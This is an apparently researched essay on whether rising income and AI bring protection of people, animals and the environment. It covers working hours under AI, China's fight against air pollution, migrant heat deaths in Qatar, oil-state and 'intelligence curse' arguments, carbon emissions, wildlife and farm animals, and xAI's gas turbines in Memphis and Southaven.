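Suppose a clerk who earns $30 an hour cuts a 40-hour week to 32 hours, giving up $240 a week in wages for an extra day off. Then an AI system becomes able to do the job for $5 an hour, and no employer will pay a person more than that. The clerk would now earn $200 for a full week. Taking the day off would mean giving up only $40, but the clerk couldn't live on the remaining $160.

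If the income effect is the stronger one, people whose wages fall will want to work more. With an elasticity of −0.10 and no other income, halving the wage would raise desired hours by about 7 percent. If AI has also reduced the hours that employers want to buy, some of those people will have more free time than they want.

Average working hours don't distinguish leisure, where a person could work more at the going wage but prefers not to, from unemployment, where a person wants work but can't get it. American hours dropped sharply during the Great Depression. Judged by hours alone, that would look like a gain in leisure. Keynes distinguished leisure from unemployment, and called job losses from new technology "technological unemployment". He regarded it as temporary and hoped that people would share the remaining work widely. But an employer who needs half as many hours can dismiss half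 the staff and leave everyone else's hours unchanged.

People can also use income that doesn't come from work to take more time off. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026), which models how AI changes the demand for labour, draws on studies of lottery winners. For each extra $100 of unearned income, Swedish winners earned about $10 less from work, and American winners about $50 less. Their wages had not fallen, so they were choosing to work less. If AI made production cheaper and people received part of the gains as dividends or public payments, many would probably make the same choice. A lower wage would add to this effect, because people would give up less pay for each hour off.

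In the paper's main version, a 1 percent rise in consumption reduces the hours people want to work for pay by about 0.3 percent if the wage stays the same. This version sets σ at 0.6, but the standard function can reproduce the historical fall in hours only if σ is above one. The model may therefore understate how much free time people would take if AI made them permanently richer.

Gethin and Saez think AI enthusiasts are repeating Keynes's mistake by expecting technology to shorten the working week on its own. They think schooling, pensions and working-time rules will determine how much people work. Andreescu and colleagues describe a future in which every country produces about €100 per hour of work by 2100, compared with a world average of €16 now. In that future, working hours fall about as much as they did between 1860 and 1980. They expect such cuts to require collective mobilisation,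 as the earlier ones did.

But unions won many of those earlier cuts in hours when employers needed their members' labour. Strikes would put much less pressure on employers if AI could do the strikers' work. Voters could still shorten the legal working week, which might spread the remaining jobs over more people, but it would not replace the pay workers had lost.

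## Clean air in China and worker safety in the Gulf

Chinese citizens cannot vote out their national government and have no independent unions, but the air in China's cities has become much cleaner since 2013. Qatar's income per person is several times China's, but many of the migrants who built its stadiums and towers worked in dangerous heat. The two cases help show whether the political route needs elections, or only a government that depends on its people in some other way.

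### How much cleaner China's air became

The main measure is PM2.5, the weight of fine particles in a cubic metre of air. Caixin Global's *China tightens air quality standards for first time in 14 years* (2026) reports that the national average fell from 68 micrograms in 2013 to 28 in 2025. Beijing's fell from 89.5 to 27. China's economy more than doubled over the same years, according to Tsinghua University's *When the New National Standards Meet the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026).

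The starting figure is a little uncertain, because only 74 cities published readings in 2013 and more than 300 do now. *China's War on Pollution* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2021) adjusted for differences between cities and found that PM2.5 fell by about 40 percent in the five years after 2013. Satellites recorded similar declines. The United States needed at least a decade and two recessions after the Clean Air Act of 1970 to cut its air pollution by a comparable percentage.

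Progress is now uneven. Xinhua's *前三季度全国PM2.5平均浓度同比下降3.9%* (2026), which reports environment ministry data, gives a national PM2.5 average of 24.9 micrograms for January to September 2026, down 3.9 percent from a year earlier. But in the 38 cities in and around Beijing, Tianjin and Hebei, the average rose by 12.1 percent, to 37 micrograms. The national figure leaves out the start of the winter heating season, so it is not comparable with the 28 micrograms for all of 2025.

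China's annual limit for fine particles (PM2.5) was 35 micrograms per cubic metre until this year. It is now 30 and will be 25 from 2031, still five times the World Health Organization's guideline. About 300,000 fewer people would die each year if every city met the 2031 limit, according to the *China H1 2026 Air quality review* (2026) by CREA, a research centre that studies energy and air pollution.

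### What households paid for clean air indoors

Chinese households showed some of their demand for clean air by buying air purifiers. *Willingness to Pay for Clean Air* (Ito and Zhang, 2018) examines sales of 690 models in 80 cities from 2006 to 2014. Some models have a HEPA filter, which catches more than 99 percent of small particles. The others can remove odours and fumes but remove few particles. If people care about particles, HEPA models should have a larger market share where the air is dirtier.

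A dirty city may differ from a clean one in other ways that affect what people buy. Ito and Zhang therefore used a 1950s policy that gave coal-fired central heating to cities north of the Huai River but not south of it. They measured PM10, which includes coarser particles, and found that it averaged 92 micrograms just south of the river and about 24 more just north of it. HEPA models made up about 60 percent of purifier sales on the southern side and over 70 percent on the northern side.

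To turn this difference into money, they fitted an equation of this kind:

ln(market share) = β·(PM10 × HEPA) + α·price + product effects + city effects

HEPA is 1 for a purifier with a HEPA filter and 0 for one without. β measures how much each microgram of pollution adds to the filter's appeal. α is negative and measures how much each extra dollar of price reduces a purifier's appeal. The ratio −β/α is the price increase that would offset one more microgram. Shops may charge more where demand is strong, so Ito and Zhang estimated α from price differences linked to the road distance between factory and city.

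Ito and Zhang found that a household would pay $1.34 a year to remove one microgram of PM10, or $32.70 a year to remove all the extra pollution from the heating policy. Over the five years they used to spread the cost of a purifier, the $32.70 adds up to about $163, more than a third of a purifier's average price. A tenth of households would pay less than $0.49 per microgram, and another tenth more than $2.92. Richer households would pay more, though Ito and Zhang caution that something else that goes with income could explain part of the difference.

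They regard $1.34 as a lower bound, partly because they assumed that the air in a home without a purifier is as dirty as the air outside. In Beijing, indoor air has about two-thirds the fine particles of outdoor air, so a purifier removes less than they assumed and buyers paid more for each microgram removed.

This is good evidence of private demand, and it does not depend on survey answers. But a purifier cleans the air in only one home and does not reduce pollution from the heating plant.

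### What changed when people could see the readings

Until 2013 most Chinese people had no reliable figures on how polluted their air was. On 27 November 2011, newspapers and the national weather service blamed dense fog for cancelled flights in Beijing and other northern cities. The fog was mostly smog, and satellite readings of haze that day were about nine times the Chinese average.

The government then installed monitors in 337 cities, home to about 98 percent of the population, and published hourly readings online. The cities joined in three waves, in an order that depended mostly on their administrative status years earlier. In *From Fog to Smog*, Barwick, Li and colleagues (2019) could therefore compare cities that had readings with cities that did not yet have them.

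Within a year of a city joining the monitoring program, purifier purchases almost doubled and began to follow the local pollution level. Bank card records show that people also began making fewer shopping trips in polluted weeks. The link between pollution and deaths weakened, mainly among people over 60. Deaths from injuries did not change, as one would expect if the readings were the cause. Barwick and colleagues put the health benefits at at least 93 billion yuan a year, nearly ten times the cost of the monitors, the purifiers and the trips people gave up.

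Ito and Zhang found the same pattern in what people would pay. They estimate $0.53 per microgram for 2006 to 2012 and $1.44 for 2013 and 2014, after newspapers began to cover smog heavily. Controlling for salaries made little difference. With the survey elasticity of 0.59, incomes would have to grow more than fivefold to produce that increase. Other things also changed in 2013, but news about pollution probably mattered far more than income over so short a period. People in poor countries may therefore spend little on clean air because they lack information about pollution, not because they care little about it.

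Some officials had been hiding the pollution. Local governments used to run the monitors, and their leaders' promotion depended partly on meeting targets. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2019) compares PM10 readings from 654 stations in 123 cities just before and after each station began sending them automatically to the central government. The instruments stayed the same, and satellites showed no sudden change in the air, but the reported level jumped by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, to an average of about 100. About a third of the pollution had been missing from the reports before automation.

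Greenstone and colleagues could test 74 cities individually, and found significant underreporting of pollution in 33. It was worse in poorer cities and in dirtier ones. Because the official readings made poor cities look cleaner than they were, a chart of those readings against income would have understated any tendency for richer cities to have cleaner air.

### Public anger and the state's own reasons

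In November 2010, China's environment ministry published draft air standards in which it described the country as not ready for a national PM2.5 limit. A second draft a year later included one. Barwick and colleagues think rising incomes and a growing middle class helped prepare the way for the change, but rising incomes cannot explain why the ministry reversed its position so quickly.

Events in that year fit better. The US embassy in Beijing posted readings from its rooftop monitor on Twitter. On 19 November 2010 it called the air "crazily bad", while the official index rated it as mildly polluted. Most Chinese people couldn't open Twitter, but activists spread word of the discrepancy on Chinese social media. In autumn 2011, environmental groups and well-known bloggers campaigned for public PM2.5 readings. Chinese scientists had also been pressing officials for years. In 2014, a year after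 a winter of extreme smog and public anger, Premier Li Keqiang declared a "war on pollution".

*Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* (Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues, 2024), a field experiment, gives stronger evidence that public complaints can clean up factories in China. It used the government's live emissions data for 24,620 large plants, which produce over three quarters of the country's industrial emissions. When a plant broke its limit, volunteers complained privately to the regulator or the firm, complained publicly on the social network Weibo, or did nothing, depending on a random draw made in advance. Over eight months, public complaints cut violations by more than 60 percent, while private complaints in almost the same words cut them by about 25 percent.

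The regulators could already see every violation, so all they learned from a complaint was that somebody minded and that other people could see it. When the researchers added ten likes and shares to a Weibo post, regulators became about 65 percent more likely to inspect the plant. Buntaine and colleagues conclude that public complaints shift regulators' attention from economic growth to avoiding unrest.

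The experiment shows how citizens can get local officials to enforce a rule, but not why the central government wanted the rule. The central government had its own reasons to reduce pollution. In 1998 it began strict controls on sulphur dioxide because acid rain was visibly damaging crops and forests. Average sulphur dioxide concentrations fell by nearly 45 percent between 1990 and 2002, when most Chinese people were still poor. Electric vehicles, which CREA now counts as a new cause of cleaner air, also help China import less oil and build an export industry.

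Public pressure also works only as far as the state allows. In 2015 the journalist Chai Jing released a documentary about smog. It was viewed more than 150 million times in three days on one website before it disappeared from the Chinese internet. The government was less willing to tolerate a film that spread blame widely than complaints about individual factories, which it has encouraged through a national hotline and official social media accounts because they help it control local officials.

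The ministry now plans to use AI to find violations and reduce site inspections, according to Beijing Youth Daily's *生态环境部：全国PM2.5平均浓度同比下降6.2%* (2026). AI may catch polluters who avoid the current monitors. But in the experiment the regulators already had the data, and they acted much more often when citizens were watching.

China's case suggests that the political route can work without elections. In China, that route required a government that worried about unrest and had some control over its officials, and a public that knew how polluted the air was. Rising income probably helped, but it is hard to find a step where it was decisive.

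### Migrant workers in the Gulf

Qatar gets most of its public revenue from oil and gas. About one resident in ten is a citizen, and migrants, mostly from South Asia, do nearly all the private-sector work. Under kafala, the Gulf's sponsorship system, a migrant's right to stay depends on an employer. Until 2020, a migrant in Qatar generally needed the employer's permission to change jobs.

Nobody knows how many of these workers died because of their jobs. The Guardian reported in 2021 that more than 6,500 migrants from five South Asian countries had died in Qatar since it won the right to host the 2022 football World Cup. That figure covers all causes of death and all occupations, not just deaths at work or on stadium construction. In its report *One is too many*, the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour, counted 50 deaths from occupational injuries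 in Qatar in 2020. That count probably understates the deaths caused by work, because officials attributed many deaths of young men to natural causes without investigating.

Heat may have caused some of those deaths. *Heat Stress Impacts on Cardiac Mortality in Nepali Migrant Workers in Qatar* (Pradhan et al., 2019) compares the deaths of Nepali workers between 2009 and 2017 with the weather. Deaths recorded as heart failure or cardiac arrest were much more common in the hot months, and the paper estimates that good protection from heat could have prevented as many as 200 of 571 such deaths. Few of the bodies had an autopsy, so the individual causes remain uncertain. But healthy young men rarely die of heart disease, and migrants must pass a medical examination before they travel.

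Qatar ended exit permits for most workers in 2018. In 2020 it let migrants change jobs without their employer's consent and adopted a minimum wage. In 2021 it extended the hours in summer when outdoor work is banned, and also banned outdoor work at any hour when an index of heat, humidity, wind and sunshine passes a set limit. The ILO reported that visits to Red Crescent clinics for heat illness fell from 1,520 in summer 2020 to 351 in summer 2022. The end of World Cup construction may explain part of that drop.

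Workers had little to do with these reforms. Qatari law does not let migrants form unions, and in 2022 the authorities detained and deported some of those who protested in Doha over unpaid wages. Their home governments had more power but often did not use it, because they need the money that migrants send home and compete with one another for jobs for their citizens. Nepal recalled its ambassador in 2013 after she called Qatar an "open jail". But in 2018, after a Filipina maid was murdered in Kuwait, the Philippines stopped sending workers there until Kuwait agreed to basic protections, including the right to keep their passports.

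Foreign attention best fits the timing of Qatar's reforms. The country was already very rich in 2010, but it made the main changes only after the World Cup had brought journalists and union campaigners. In 2014 workers' delegates filed a formal complaint at the ILO, which closed the case in 2017 after Qatar agreed to a reform programme. Qatar also needed foreign allies that year, because Saudi Arabia and three other Arab states had cut ties with it.

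Qatar's neighbour the United Arab Emirates relaxed its limits on changing jobs in 2011, though it was not preparing to host a World Cup. Naidu, Nyarko and Wang (2016), in *Monopsony Power in Migrant Labor Markets*, found that this raised the pay of migrants already in the country, because employers had to compete to keep them, but lowered the pay of new recruits. Kuwait, another neighbour, tightened its rules in 2025 by requiring migrants in private firms to get their employer's approval before leaving the country.

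Citizens of the Gulf states live very differently from the migrants who work there. Qataris get free health care and schooling, help with housing, and a good chance of a well-paid government job, usually indoors. From 2021, the lowest-paid migrants in Qatar were entitled to a basic wage of 1,000 riyals a month, about $275, plus food and housing or an allowance for them. National income per person is therefore a poor guide to what a labourer could pay for safety.

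### Does oil money weaken accountability?

Some political scientists would expect this from an oil state. A government that sells oil can buy support and pay its police without relying on most people to work, prosper and tolerate taxes, as a government funded by taxes must. Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, reviews the research and finds robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer and increases some kinds of corruption.

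The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in 2011. A simple comparison of countries can mislead, because bad government may make a country dependent on oil by holding back its other industries. Using data from 1800 to 2006 and statistical models that remove fixed differences between countries, they tested whether a given country grew less democratic as its oil income rose. They found no general tendency for this to happen.

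Andersen and Ross replied that the long period hides the effect. Before the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil, and afterwards governments took most of it. If oil money protects rulers only when they receive it, the effect should appear in the later decades, and Andersen and Ross do find that oil made a move to democracy less likely then. Their reply is convincing because it follows from how the curse is supposed to work. But it leaves only a few decades of evidence, much of it from neighbouring Middle Eastern countries that have other things in common.

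Oil does not always lead to bad government. Van der Ploeg (2011), in *Natural Resources*, cites Norway and diamond-rich Botswana as countries that did well with great natural wealth, though Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil. The research is mostly about whether autocrats stay in power, not whether builders get shade and water. Rich countries without oil have also treated migrant labourers badly, so Qatar's treatment of them may have as much to do with who counts as a citizen as with gas.

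### States that live on AI instead of people

The essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) applies the oil argument to artificial intelligence. If AI systems can do most work more cheaply than people, companies will get their profits and governments their taxes from AI. Both would then have less reason to pay for people's schooling and health or to listen to them. Drago and Laine want technical work to prevent AI catastrophes, so that fear of catastrophe does not justify handing control to a few people. They also want AI tools that keep ordinary people economically useful, and stronger democratic institutions.

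The Gulf partly supports this and partly contradicts it. Qatar looks after its citizens well although it has little need of them as workers or taxpayers, while the migrants whose labour is essential worked in the heat. Being useful to an economy gives people power only if they can withhold their work and are hard to replace. Nepali builders could not withhold their work, and recruiters could always find others in Nepal to replace them.

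Qatar can afford to be generous to its citizens because it has so few of them. If a government earns $30 billion a year from a resource, that is $100,000 each for 300,000 citizens but only $100 each for 300 million. AI could put everyone in the position of the Qatari citizen, but for a large country it would have to bring in far more than oil does. That is possible if AI really does most of the work, though people would still depend on their rulers' willingness to share the income.

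The comparison with oil also has economic weaknesses. An oil field can't move, and its owner can earn far more from it than it costs to run. AI developers compete with one another and have to keep spending to stay ahead. If competition brought the price of AI close to its cost, most of the gain would go to its users, leaving less profit to fund governments. An AI company with no serious rivals would be much more like an oil state.

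Most evidence on the resource curse also comes from countries that were already autocracies when the money arrived. We can learn little from it about a democracy whose voters still have their rights when AI revenue starts to replace income tax. Norway is a more relevant example, though oil never made its workers unnecessary.

The comparison with oil states may understate the risk in one respect. Oil states still need people to work as police officers, soldiers and clerks, and these people can refuse orders or change sides. A government that used AI for this work would depend less on people's cooperation. Chinese regulators acted on public complaints partly to avoid unrest. If AI made unrest easy to predict and contain, regulators would have less reason to inspect factories.

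## Carbon, wild species and farm animals: where higher income did not bring protection

Qatar's migrant builders had little money and no vote, but they could protest, at the risk of deportation. Future generations, who will live with today's carbon dioxide, cannot protest, and neither can wild or farm animals. Economic growth was slow to bring cuts in carbon emissions, and it has done little for wild species or farm animals.

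### Carbon dioxide and income

Carbon dioxide from a power station spreads through the whole atmosphere, and some of it stays for centuries. People near the power station therefore suffer only a tiny part of the harm.

World emissions from fossil fuels and cement will fall by about 0.4 percent in 2026, to 38.2 billion tonnes, according to the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026). This is not much of a turning point. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) attributes the dip largely to lower oil use after the Iran conflict closed the strait of Hormuz, and gives a range from a fall of 1.5 percent to a rise of 0.6 percent. Total emissions, which include deforestation and other changes in land use, will reach a record 43.3 billion tonnes, although their growth slowed to 0.3 percent a year over the past decade, from 1.7 percent in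 the decade before.

Some economists do find an upside-down U for carbon. *Economic development, carbon emissions and climate policies* (Bettarelli, Furceri and colleagues, 2025) compares emissions and income per person in 191 countries from 1989 to 2022. Emissions rose with income up to about $25,000 per person, then fell. But among the 39 advanced economies alone, the curve only flattened somewhat, although emissions per person in those countries as a whole have been falling for more than a decade. The paper's equation includes a separate effect for each year, so a fall that happens in all countries at once counts as an effect of the year, not of income. One would expect this flatter curve if new technology and policies had reached most rich countries at about the same time.

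More countries are cutting emissions while their economies grow. CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026) counts 40 economies with a significant fall in fossil emissions between 2016 and 2025, up from 22 in the previous decade. Together they produce 26 percent of the world's fossil emissions.

A rich country could get onto that list by importing its steel instead of making it. Consumption-based emissions correct for this by adding the carbon emitted to make a country's imports and subtracting the carbon emitted to make its exports. Our World in Data's *Many countries have decoupled economic growth from CO₂ emissions* (2021) shows that these emissions also fell in many rich countries. Countries that grew while cutting emissions include Britain, France, Germany, Sweden, Denmark and Italy. American consumption-based emissions rose through the 1990s but fell a lot after 2005. So moving factories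 abroad explains only part of the decline in rich countries.

Green's *92% of the global economy is decoupling emissions from growth* reports an analysis by the Energy & Climate Intelligence Unit, a British think tank. The 92 percent includes "relative" decoupling, where emissions rise more slowly than the economy. This lowers emissions per unit of output but doesn't help the atmosphere, because total emissions still rise.

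### Policy or cheaper clean energy?

*Climate policy portfolios that accelerate emission reductions* (Arvanitopoulos, Bulian and colleagues, 2026) counted 3,917 climate policies that 43 countries adopted between 2000 and 2022. It controlled for income, the size of the service sector, imports and several other factors. Each extra policy was associated with about 0.055 percent less carbon dioxide per dollar of GDP, so 100 policies were associated with about 5 percent less. By this estimate, the policies together avoided 3.1 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2022, roughly a tenth of what these countries would otherwise have emitted.

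This method counts an information campaign the same as a carbon tax, and countries that pass many climate laws may differ from others in ways the controls miss. Arvanitopoulos and colleagues also cite a stricter study, which looked for sudden drops in a sector's emissions soon after new policies. It found 69 such drops, which cut emissions by 0.6 to 1.8 billion tonnes in total. That range probably understates the effect of policy, because a policy that works gradually never causes a sudden drop. The size of the true effect is uncertain, but it is very unlikely to be zero.

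American power companies moved from coal to gas mainly because gas was cheaper, though federal policies reinforced the shift. Solar, wind and electric vehicles now offset about two-thirds of the emissions that rising energy demand would otherwise add. A University of East Anglia study, described in 央广网's *《自然·气候变化》刊发研究显示：2026年全球二氧化碳排放量将暂时下降* (2026), projects that growth and changes in energy use would add 2.59 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2025 and 2028. These technologies would offset 1.64 billion tonnes of that on current trends and 2 billion with faster deployment, so emissions would rise in either case.

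The effects of policy and cheap energy are also hard to separate, because governments helped make clean energy cheap. German subsidies in the 2000s created much of the early market for solar panels, and Chinese manufacturers, with state support, then brought the price down. If German voters supported the subsidies partly because they were rich enough to afford them, Germany's high income has helped countries that are still poor to generate cleaner power. Rich countries may have helped poorer ones give up leaded petrol in the same way.

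### Why countries wait for one another

Suppose there are ten equal countries, and cutting a tonne of carbon dioxide costs $60 and prevents $200 of damage, spread evenly among them. A country that cuts a tonne by itself pays $60 for a benefit of $20. If all ten cut a tonne, each pays $60 and gains $200, a profit of $140. But a country that lets the other nine do it gains $180 and pays nothing. Economists call this free riding. The resident who won't pay for the power station's filter is also free riding, but a government can require the filter by law, and there is no world government to require carbon cuts. The Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each country choose its own target and has no penalty for missing it.

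Higher income does not help much here. If incomes doubled, the value of the avoided damage would rise from $20 to about $30 per country at the survey elasticity of 0.59, still only half the cost. A fall in the cost from $60 to $15 would do far more, because each country would then gain by cutting emissions even if the others did not. This may be why solar panels have spread faster than strict carbon taxes. The Energy Transitions Commission's *Energy Transition Monitor 2026* (2026) estimates that clean electricity could remove about 60 percent of world emissions at little or no extra cost. Removing the other 40 percent, from aviation, shipping, industrial heat and farming, would cost extra and so still depends on someone being willing to pay.

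The example also understates the problem because it assumes that everyone harmed lives in one of the ten countries today, when much of the damage will fall on people who have not been born. The fourth condition therefore failed for carbon. Many people want a stable climate, but voters in one country cannot make other countries cut their emissions, and later generations cannot vote on today's policies.

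### Wild species

World income per person roughly doubled between 1970 and 2022. Over the same period, the wildlife populations in the Living Planet Index declined by an average of 73 percent, according to WWF's *Living Planet Report 2026*. The index follows monitored populations of mammals, birds, fish, reptiles and amphibians, but not insects or plants.

The figure is easy to misread. Ritchie (2026), in *A 73% average decline in wildlife populations*, explains that it does not mean the world has lost 73 percent of its animals or species. The index is a weighted geometric mean of the changes in 35,803 populations, and a geometric mean is very sensitive to steep falls. Take three populations with equal weight. One crashes from 100 animals to 1, one stays at 1,000, and one grows from 1,000 to 2,000. The average change is

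(0.01 × 1 × 2)^(1/3) = 0.27

so the index falls by 73 percent, although only one population shrank and the number of animals rose from 2,100 to 3,001. In the real data, 50 percent of the populations were declining, 43 percent increasing and 7 percent stable. Ritchie also points out that the change from 69 percent in the 2022 edition to 73 percent in 2024 came almost entirely from new data and from changes in which populations the index included.

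So the index is good evidence that many populations have collapsed, but it is a poor guide to the total number of wild animals. Other measures also suggest that wildlife is in serious decline. WWF reports that species are going extinct at 100 or more times the natural background rate, and that indices of extinction risk and of intact ecosystems are worsening too.

People have become willing to pay more for nature, and Drupp and colleagues calculate that the World Bank should value forests about 40 percent higher to allow for this. This greater willingness to pay mostly does not increase supply, as a rising price would in a market, because the people who decide what happens to the land do not receive what others would pay.

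Suppose a rancher can earn $300 a year from a hectare of cleared forest, and people around the world would together pay $500 a year to keep the trees and the animals living there. Nobody collects that money and pays the rancher, so the rancher clears the land. If everyone gets richer and would together pay $1,000, the rancher still earns nothing from standing forest. Richer people may also buy more beef, which makes clearing more profitable, so rising income can speed up the forest's destruction even as people value it more.

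The location of the forest also matters. The largest gains in carbon from planting and regrowing trees are in China, the European Union and the United States, according to the Global Carbon Project. Brazil and Indonesia also regrow forest, but deforestation there releases more carbon than the new trees absorb. Many of the people who would pay most to protect tropical wildlife live in other countries and have no vote where the animals live. They can give money through conservation charities or foreign aid, but each of them can also leave others to pay.

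Some conservation efforts work. *WWF Living Planet Report 2026 reveals "rational basis for hope"* (2026) reports that the number of wild tigers has risen by more than 70 percent in 15 years, and that green sea turtles and Atlantic bluefin tuna are no longer listed as endangered. The tiger's recovery owes a lot to India and Nepal, neither of which is rich, so a country does not need a high income to protect a species. The tiger's popularity probably helps, though. Fewer people donate to save frogs, and a larger share of populations is declining among amphibians than among mammals.

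Species also differ from clean air because their loss can be permanent. A city that gets rich and cleans up its chimneys can have good air within a few years, but a country that gets rich cannot bring back an extinct bird, however much it is willing to spend.

### Farm animals

Income growth has directly increased the harm to farm animals. World meat production has grown roughly fivefold since 1961, while the human population has less than tripled. The average person in China ate under 5 kilograms of meat a year in the early 1960s and now eats more than 60. The average American eats over 100. Meat consumption rises more slowly at high incomes and has recently fallen in a few rich countries, including Germany, but people there still eat far more meat than people in most poor countries.

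Farming methods change with income too. As wages rise, farmers save money by replacing farmhands with buildings and machines, and by keeping thousands of animals indoors where a few workers can feed them. People also shift towards chicken, which is cheap. One beef animal yields as much meat as more than 100 chickens, so a household that switches from beef to chicken, perhaps to reduce its carbon emissions, causes many more animals to be raised, usually in crowded sheds. Farmers now slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, most of them chickens.

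If rising income protected these animals as it did clean air, richer people would seek better conditions for them. Some do, especially when they vote. In 2008, 63 percent of California's voters backed a law against cages too small for hens to spread their wings. About the same share voted in 2018 for a stricter law, which also covers eggs and pork from other states. In Massachusetts, 78 percent supported a similar law in 2016. The European Union banned the most basic hen cages from 2012. These places are rich, but Florida, which is not especially rich, had already voted in 2002 to ban narrow crates for pregnant pigs.

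Shoppers have been much less generous. A majority of California voters backed the 2008 law, but most of those supporters were still buying the kind of eggs it banned. Anyone could buy cage-free eggs at the time, yet they made up well under a tenth of the eggs sold in America.

A shopper can buy cheap eggs from caged hens and vote to ban them without being a hypocrite. An American eats about 280 eggs a year, roughly what one hen lays. Suppose cage-free eggs cost 3 cents more each, or about $8 a year, and the shopper would pay 50 cents a year for each hen that leaves its cage. Buying cage-free eggs frees one hen, so the shopper pays $8 for something worth 50 cents to them. In a state of a million such people, a law also costs the shopper $8, but it frees a million hens. Even if the shopper's concern fades quickly after the first hundred hens, the law is worth about $50 to them. A country that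 emits carbon dioxide while calling for a treaty is in the same position.

Two less flattering explanations probably play a part. One vote almost never decides a result, so people can vote for a measure to feel humane without changing what they pay, and some voters may not have expected prices to rise. Voters in rich places will often accept paying a few cents more for an egg, but so far they have not accepted a large change in what they eat, which suggests that their concern has a fairly low price limit. In 2022, 63 percent of Swiss voters rejected a proposal to end intensive animal farming, which would have affected most meat and applied to imports. In 2024, about 85 percent of voters in Sonoma County, a prosperous part of California, rejected a ban on large animal farms.

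### Having demand and being an object of concern

A resident of a smoky city who wants clean air can move, pay or vote to get it. A hen would benefit from more space but has no income, so its willingness to pay is zero however rich the economy becomes. It gets more space only if some human wants it to. Rising income helps people with money or political power get what they want, but it helps others only as far as those people care about them.

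Concern for others is usually weaker than self-interest, and it also responds differently when things get worse. When city air gets dirtier, residents cough and want it cleaned up more than before. If a farmer puts another hen into a cage, no shopper is worse off, eggs get slightly cheaper, and shoppers don't find out unless a campaigner films inside the shed.

The ozone layer is a global good that did get protection. It shields everyone from ultraviolet light, including people in poor countries and people not yet born. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to limit the chemicals that were destroying it. Every member of the United Nations later joined, and countries have since phased out about 99 percent of those chemicals. But countries were much less tempted to free ride here. EPA estimated in 1988 that the United States would gain more than 60 times what it spent even if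 it acted alone, largely because fewer Americans would die of skin cancer. Only a few companies made the chemicals, and substitutes were within reach. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and richer members later paid poorer ones' costs. Future generations benefited because their interests happened to match those of Americans at the time. The treaty shows that a global good can get protection when powerful countries want it for themselves.

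Children complicate the distinction between protection that people demand for themselves and protection that depends on others' concern. They have no votes and hardly any money, yet rich societies spend heavily on their health and schooling and keep them out of mines. Concern protects children about as well as their own demand could, because most parents care a great deal, see their children every day and can vote. Those without money or power can therefore still be protected, but their protection depends on how much the people with power care about them and can see of what happens to them.

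The abolition of slavery in most of the British Empire shows that people will sometimes pay to help strangers too. Hundreds of thousands of Britons signed petitions against slavery, though a large uprising of enslaved people in Jamaica in 1831 also put pressure on Parliament. The act of 1833 cost the government £20 million, about 40 percent of its yearly spending. All of that money went to the slave owners, and most of the people they had enslaved had to keep working for them without pay, as "apprentices", until 1838.

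## Data centres and their neighbours, 2024 to 2026

Unlike farm animals and future generations, people who live next to an AI data centre can object for themselves, because they have incomes, votes and access to the courts. But the companies building data centres are in a hurry. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that American data centres used about 4.7 percent of the country's electricity in 2024 and could use 9.5 to 15.3 percent by 2030, largely because of AI. Connecting a large data centre to the grid can take years, so some companies burn gas on site instead. The building boom therefore tests whether people who want clean air, quiet and water can still limit what an industry does.

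### Memphis: turbines first, permit later

The longest dispute is around Memphis, Tennessee, where Elon Musk's company xAI built two data centres, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, to train its chatbot Grok. Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought xAI in early 2026 and renamed it SpaceXAI. Musk has said a new building could have taken two years, so xAI looked for an empty factory. It found one in a South Memphis industrial district surrounded by mostly Black neighbourhoods, according to Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*.

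xAI began running portable gas turbines there in June 2024 and applied for air permits about six months later. Its environmental consultant argued that temporary sources could run for up to 364 days a year without one, in remarks that Willison, in *How come I can’t breathe?*, quotes. County officials also took the view that the turbines needed no permit, although EPA had said for decades that such machines do, according to Floodlight's *A different set of rules*.

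xAI's air permit application for its Memphis supercomputer covered 15 turbines. In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a non-profit legal group, flew over the site and found 35. The county health department approved the 15 in July 2025, although residents wanted it to shut the site and fine the company (Wittenberg, 2025, *Musk's xAI gets air permit for Memphis supercomputer*).

The permit made a difference by requiring all 15 turbines to use selective catalytic reduction, in which ammonia and a catalyst turn most of the nitrogen oxides in the exhaust into nitrogen and water. Nitrogen oxides irritate the lungs and help form smog and fine particles.

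Researchers at the University of Tennessee used satellite data, at TIME's request, to compare nitrogen dioxide levels in South Memphis before and after June 2024. The average rose by only 3 percent, but peak levels right around the data centre rose by 79 percent. Most of the district's pollution came from other sources, so the extra burden fell mainly on people close to the site.

### The same plan across the state line

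Colossus 2 is also in Memphis, but its turbines are just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that the turbines would not need permits. The regulator called them mobile because each sat on a trailer, and temporary because each would stay less than 12 months, according to Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*. xAI installed 27 of them between August and December.

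In January 2026 the EPA repeated that such machines need permits. By then xAI had applied to build a permanent plant of 41 turbines at Southaven. More than 300 people came to a public hearing on the plant in February, and every speaker opposed it. Local reporters saw nobody there from the state's permit board.

The board approved the plant unanimously on 10 March. An xAI representative told the board that the permit "goes above and beyond what is required by law", the Mississippi Free Press reported. A week before the vote, SpaceX's president had discussed the project with President Trump at the White House, according to *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines* (Wittenberg, 2026).

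Local officials had financial reasons to agree. Southaven's mayor expected more than 100 jobs and about $60 million in extra revenue for the city, the county and the schools. Mississippi's governor called the $20 billion project the largest private investment in the state's history.

The permanent plant will be much cleaner than the temporary turbines it replaces, because its permit requires selective catalytic reduction and continuous monitoring. Qiang and colleagues estimate that the temporary turbines emitted nitrogen oxides at about five times the rate allowed for the permanent ones. But xAI kept adding temporary turbines while it built the plant. The state counted 46 in May, 60 in June and 69 in July.

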